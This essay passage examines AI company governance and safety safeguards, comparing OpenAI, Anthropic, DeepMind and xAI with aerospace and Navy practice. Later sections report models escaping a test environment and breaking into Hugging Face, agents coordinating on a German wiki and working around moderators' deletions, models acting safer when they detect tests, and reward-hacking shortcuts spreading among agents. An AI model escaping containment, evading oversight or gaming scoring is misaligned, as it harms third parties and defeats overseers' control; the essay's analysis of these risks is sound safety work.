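In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's trustees have yet to publicly oppose the founders on a decision that would cost the company a lot of money, though a board at OpenAI did oppose its chief executive.

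### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. On paper, that board was among the best protected from investors, who had no vote in choosing its members. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, did not have a seat.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and no court overturned the decision. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact.

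Altman returned four days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The four could have kept control of OpenAI, but nearly all of its employees might have quit.

This is strong evidence for the workforce view of who holds power, since employees beat a board that investors could not remove, but it is weaker evidence about safety. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. The directors also explained their decision so briefly that staff had little reason to support them. Engineers might give more support to a board that dismissed a chief executive for overruling a documented safety objection.

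Anthropic could face a similar conflict. Its trust could one day use its directors to remove a founder from management, but the founder's colleagues could threaten to leave, and they would own stock that loses value if the company breaks up. Founders and employees can also overrule the trust by acting together, which gives them a lawful way to do roughly what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign.

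### Conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation to raise money more easily. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 per cent stake and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, which is more power than Anthropic's trust has. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities' assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object, and they used that position to set conditions.

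California's memorandum with OpenAI gives the foundation's safety and security committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This duty is much more definite than the general duty of a public benefit corporation. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to intervene to change that decision.

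Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they would be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, are directors only of the foundation, though Christiano observes the company's board without a vote. Unlike most of Anthropic's trustees, both are specialists in the technology.

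If Altman left, these rights would remain in place, because none of them depends on a founder's stake. They depend on the foundation's directors and on state officials, who will also be replaced over time. A critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price and the company then asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. A new attorney general might agree, particularly if nothing had gone wrong in the meantime.

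### Founders or trustees as guardians

A good argument for founder control is that founders usually know the technology and can accept a bad quarter without losing their jobs. Staff are also more likely to follow them. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, most employees threatened to leave. Anthropic calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But nobody can easily correct a founder who changes his mind or gets something wrong, and founders grow old, quarrel and leave.

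A trust can last much longer than founder control and has no shares to sell. But trustees meet less often than managers do, learn most of what they know from managers, and may come to see their job as avoiding scandal. Anthropic's combination of founders and a trust has some advantages. The founders can educate the trustees while both have power, and the trustees can learn to disagree before they have to run things without the founders. That works only if the trustees practise disagreeing, because trustees who had always agreed with the founders would be badly prepared for their departure.

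Neither arrangement removes commercial pressure. Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one already sell it chips or computing capacity. They got no general voting rights, but Zinner points out that their contracts give them rights when rent or deliveries are late. There is no sign that any of them has used those rights to press Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year from 30 September 2026.

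Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. On Zinner's figures, roughly $17 billion of Anthropic's commitments would fall due in that time, whether or not it released anything. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so in 2026 it could afford to wait. A future board with the same votes but much less cash might not feel able to delay a launch.

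### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, tried to protect their mission by contract when they sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google promised to set up an ethics board, and reportedly also promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It never published the board's membership.

In the years after Google bought the company, DeepMind's founders sought a separate legal structure to give it more independence, at one point modelled on a non-profit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google already owned the company and paid for its computers and salaries, so the founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to leave. They would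 have done better to settle the structure before the sale.

In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put DeepMind's leader, Hassabis, in charge of the combined laboratory. He had far more staff and influence than he would have had at an independent DeepMind, but he still answered to Google's chief executive.

Some release practices changed after the merger. In 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained to follow safety rules, but did not release it to the public. The combined laboratory began releasing its Gemini models in December 2023. It published a policy on dangerous capabilities in 2024, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The merger may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google would have been under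 pressure to respond even if the two laboratories had stayed separate.

The change is easier to see in the military promise. In 2024 almost 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but Google did not. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may have been right that the world had changed since 2014, but a founder who was still in charge helped set aside a commitment he had once asked a buyer to make, and the employees who objected could not stop him.

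### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others and registered it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. A company's legal form can't protect its mission from someone with enough votes to change that form, as Musk had at xAI.

xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so control never changed hands. The engineers did change. At least four of the 11 other co-founders had left before SpaceX bought xAI, two more announced their departures within days, and by the end of March press reports had all of them gone. One of the earlier leavers, Igor Babuschkin, planned to invest in AI safety research.

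xAI's safety record was poor well before the SpaceX deal. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety policy and published one that August. In July its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X. Around the start of 2026 Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Just after the takeover, former employees told The Verge that little remained of the company's safety work, but they were describing what they had seen before it. The takeover can't have caused those failures.

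SpaceX engineers test rockets and capsules that carry people. Musk owns both companies, so he has the authority to bring some of those engineers' habits to xAI, but a rocket engineer can't simply show a chatbot team which test readings to worry about. All 11 of Musk's xAI co-founders have left, so the engineers hired since will learn mainly from him and one another what counts as a good reason to delay a release.

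## Which safeguards could work inside frontier AI developers

Founders and trustees can choose who runs an AI company, but stopping an unsafe release usually depends on people much lower in the company. Someone has to notice the danger, and the people planning the release have to listen. At the valve company, the test engineer would have a better chance of stopping a delivery if her boss had no schedule to meet and a written rule limited how far a reading could drift. It would also help if nobody could punish her for objecting, an outside inspector could read her data, and new colleagues had heard about the valve that burst. Frontier AI developers have begun to adopt some of these safeguards.

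### OpenAI's safety teams move under research

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

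OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened, according to WIRED. He argued that safety work should therefore have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). His argument is reasonable, because a separate team that first sees a model two weeks before release can approve or refuse it but is too late to change how the company trained it.

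Like OpenAI, the Navy's reactor programme rejected a separate safety department. But federal law protects the programme director's position, whereas OpenAI can reorganise its safety teams whenever it chooses. Jain is the third person to lead safety systems at OpenAI since 2024. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she may have to slow her own projects for safety reasons. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can still halt a release, but only if it learns of a safety problem in time.

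OpenAI also divided up its preparedness work, which deals with catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now share the work. TNW worries that no single team has an overall view of the risks, but notes that warnings filed with a central team can still be ignored.

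In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. This shows that someone could still slow a model after the July changes. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it is hard to credit either the old structure or the new one.

Dulac and colleagues suggested watching whether a safety office can still attract the best engineers, and by that measure OpenAI's record is discouraging. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently quit, told Fortune in 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that early in 2026 the company broke up a seven-person team that promoted its founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, later left. So did the head of ethics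 and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But TNW cites a count of 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026, so some of the safety departures may reflect wider turmoil.

### Written limits on release

SUBSAFE's written requirements worked because engineers knew how to test a weld and the manager with the deadline could not waive the test. AI companies have safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger protections before going further with a model that crosses one. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can amend them.

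Both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise, arguing that one company's pause would do little good while others carried on. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports.

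The Navy often changed SUBSAFE's requirements too, so amendments are not a bad sign in themselves. But those requirements did not depend on how carefully a rival shipyard worked. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an essay on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how an amendment can hide a problem. After a test by risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, they changed the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, after rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run on its deposits.

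OpenAI's framework faced a serious test in July 2026, when models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that AI safety experts thought the models might already have reached a category that was supposed to require a temporary halt under OpenAI's own policy. The August slowdown shows that the critical threshold had some effect, though OpenAI may have applied it one model too late.

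Anthropic's thresholds have also proved hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the company's account of the risk of AI automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not say for certain, even after seeing extensive private data. A rule that the valve company must not ship a valve after a reading drifts by 2 per cent would leave much less room for argument.

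Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed in advance which concerns will be decisive. They give the example of an "error budget", a limit on downtime that engineers who run large online services often agree on with managers. A service meant to work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If it uses up those minutes, the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the limit, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult and require a written review afterwards.

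The error budget shows that software companies can commit themselves to delays, but not where they should set the limit for a dangerous model. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than downtime, and other people may bear most of the harm, whereas a company that causes downtime quickly loses money itself.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model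 for capabilities research.

Stopping work before an accident is unusual. NASA and the Navy made most of their major reforms after people died. But a six-week delay is short, so its value depends mainly on what Anthropic fixes in that time.

The delay is good evidence of what Amodei wants but weaker evidence that Anthropic has a safeguard that would outlast his tenure, because a successor could look at the same facts and start training on time. A delay that a safety team imposed on a reluctant chief executive would be stronger evidence of such a safeguard.

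### Protection for people who object

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that could penalise them. NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations. The system works because the people who receive the reports have no power over the pilots' careers and aren't responsible for keeping flights on schedule.

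Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and some feared losing their shares if they refused. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

A lawsuit against xAI concerns events before that law took effect. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, one of the company's early engineers, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. Kim alleges that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, disregarded this and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim proposed. Kim says he was about to present on AI safety to the company's leaders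 when Ba fired him in September 2025.

These are only allegations, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. If they are true, Kim's warnings had to pass through the person he disagreed with. Hopkins's reporting scheme would have sent his warnings to a more senior manager and a corporate safety centre at the same time.

Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Leading AI researchers can usually find another job, so they are freer to object than most engineers. Kroll and colleagues observe that experts leave companies they think are not serious about safety. But each departure leaves fewer people to object to the next release, and the company may find it easier to replace critics than to address their objections.

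Appointing an official critic is not a reliable substitute for real dissent. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was only a procedure. They think critics also need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

### Assessors inside the building

The Air Force's outside engineers understood rockets, could read a supplier's test data, and worked for a customer that could refuse to launch. Outside assessors of AI companies have expertise and growing access, but they can't stop a release.

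*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside assessments relied on public information. When companies gave more access, it was usually under private contracts, and they could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first describes the best current practice. The second, the paper's near-term goal for leading companies, requires more private information and less reliance on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they could benefit if companies took their advice.

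In October, a METR team began to receive access like that of Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

Redaction can remove important evidence from an independent assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe in general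 terms what was missing.

Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because explaining how to speed up AI research could accelerate the race. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies give the full report to their boards and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee could then read the parts withheld from the public.

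In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Having four assessors makes it harder for one that is friendly to OpenAI to shape the overall assessment. But each sees only what its scope allows, so all four could miss a danger that falls between their scopes.

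*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. SE Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff from work on Anthropic.

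That criticism came before the November reports, in which METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about its early-warning threshold. The disagreement is some evidence that METR can judge independently. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement, whereas nuclear plants can't dismiss their resident inspectors. Working at both companies should help METR notice if one has lower standards, but any blind spots METR has would affect both.

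### Teaching newcomers about past failures

Every year, SUBSAFE's headquarters staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The lesson works because the rules they apply deal with the faults that probably sank Thresher. The AI industry has had few accidents it could use this way, but the Hugging Face breach is a good candidate.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment that had no direct internet access. They hacked across OpenAI's corporate network until they reached the internet, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to get into Hugging Face's internal data. According to TNW, the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. A newcomer who knows the story will probably ask what else a test machine can reach, and who would notice if a model reached it.

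OpenAI disclosed the breach at Black Hat, a security conference, so engineers at other companies can learn from it too. But the company appears not to have told the public about another episode. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and that when moderators began to delete the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who found the activity inferred that OpenAI employees knew about it.

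An AI company could teach its staff about such episodes in private, but there is little public sign of anything like the Navy's yearly training. Kroll and colleagues also recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. This lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. But an imagined accident will probably persuade a sceptical manager less than a real accident would, and people tend to imagine failures they already understand.

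### Where the comparison with aerospace fails

Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that nobody can set such a target for AI alignment, because researchers lack both records of past failures and clear definitions of failure, and the systems keep changing.

Suppose a company did agree on one kind of failure and wanted 95 per cent confidence that it happens in fewer than one conversation in a million. It would need about 3 million test conversations with no failures. If people held a billion conversations with the model, a failure rate just below that limit would still produce almost a thousand failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for a product that people can ask to do almost anything.

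People can disagree widely about risk even when a design is fixed. According to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. The shuttle's eventual record was much closer to the engineers' figure. There is no comparable record of catastrophic AI failures to check risk estimates against.

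Models may also behave more safely when they detect a test, so a model could pass because it detected the test. A second laboratory could have exposed the false test results for the Navy's steel, but testing a model again may not help if it detects the second test too.

An AI company that delays a release can lose customers to rivals, a pressure the Navy doesn't face when it keeps a submarine in port. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise both reflect this pressure. AI companies also hire faster, and a workforce that doubles every year soon has more newcomers than people who can teach them.

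Engineers' work is also changing at the leading AI companies, where models now write most of the code and lead some of the research.

Engineers who mostly review AI's work may slowly lose the skill to judge it. NASA's engineers became worse at judging contractors after they stopped building hardware themselves. But AI could also improve review, for example by checking every line of code when a tired person would skim, so safety could improve or get worse. Either way, many of an AI company's working habits are now patterns in how its models behave.

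### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

When AI agents work in groups, one agent may see how another finished a task. An agent can cheat by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. Vaid (2026) studied how this cheating spreads among such agents.

Agents that copy each other's shortcuts would resemble the newcomers in MacNeil and Sherif's dark-room experiment, who adopted exaggerated estimates from the people around them. At the valve company, a tester would probably become more careful after watching a manager reject a colleague's falsified report. An AI company can't assume that its agents would respond the same way, because agents that see a shortcut rejected still learn that it exists.

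Companies can control AI agents in ways they can't control people. They can wipe an agent's working memory between tasks, keep it from seeing what other agents do, or replace every copy of a model in a day. But replacing a model also replaces that entire part of the workforce, so any careful habits the old agents learned on the job will disappear unless the company puts them into the new model's training and instructions. Bad habits could return if the company trains the new model on the old one's work.

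An AI company has to pass its norms on to AI agents as well as staff, and it can't assume that agents will learn them by working beside careful colleagues. It could test whether they have by planting a shortcut in one agent's work and recording whether other agents copy, ignore or report it. The company should also check what happens after a report, because if a manager can tell the agent that flagged the problem to continue, that agent has no more power than the valve company's test engineer.

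### Whether the old lessons apply

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers exaggerate how new their problems are. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl, but organisations failed to act on them. They see the same conditions in AI companies, including constant rush, hostility to bad news, targets that reward launches, and safety reviewers without a veto. They also warn that good test scores for a model do not make the whole system safe, any more than sound parts guarantee a safe aircraft.

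Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the submarine Scorpion as a SUBSAFE ship lost after a rushed overhaul, but the Navy had not certified it, and one of its own torpedoes may have sunk it. Many of their AI examples concern biased medical or image-recognition software. They also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, so they have little to say about models that look for ways around their controls, a problem that physical parts such as O-rings don't pose.

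Others think AI is too different from fields like submarine engineering, because most safety engineering begins with a list of known hazards. The Navy knew it had to keep water out of a submarine, but nobody can list everything a general AI model must not do, or test everything someone might ask of it. Navaie makes this argument, yet still wants AI researchers to adopt the aviation principle that worse possible failures require stronger evidence. He also wants independent checks, and found none in his pilot study of ten alignment papers, though he coded the papers alone.

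The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone can measure the danger than about how to run a company. An AI company can protect an engineer who objects, or let someone with no launch date to meet stop a release, without a complete theory of failure. But that person also has to know when to object. The valve company's test engineer noticed the drift because she had seen hundreds of normal readings, and nobody has that much experience with a model only a few weeks old.

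### The five safeguards at AI companies in December 2026

| Safeguard | What made it work in aerospace or the Navy | Do AI companies meet that condition? | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function outside the product chain | People without a deadline could stop the work, and successors kept that power | Partly. OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, but its safety teams report to a research executive | OpenAI slowed a model in August, but has not said who decided |
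| Written release criteria | Engineers agreed on what to measure, and the programme manager could not waive it | Mostly not. Companies write, interpret and amend their own thresholds | METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed one |
| Protected reporting | Reports went to people with no schedule to meet and no power to punish | Unclear. Legal protection in California is new | A former xAI engineer alleges that his supervisor fired him for raising concerns |
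| Outside assessors with access | A customer or regulator could act on what they found | Access is improving, but assessors have no power to stop a release | METR questioned Anthropic's judgement in public, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Retelling of past failures | Staff regularly heard about real accidents and knew which rules came from them | Little public sign of it | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but apparently not the wiki episode |
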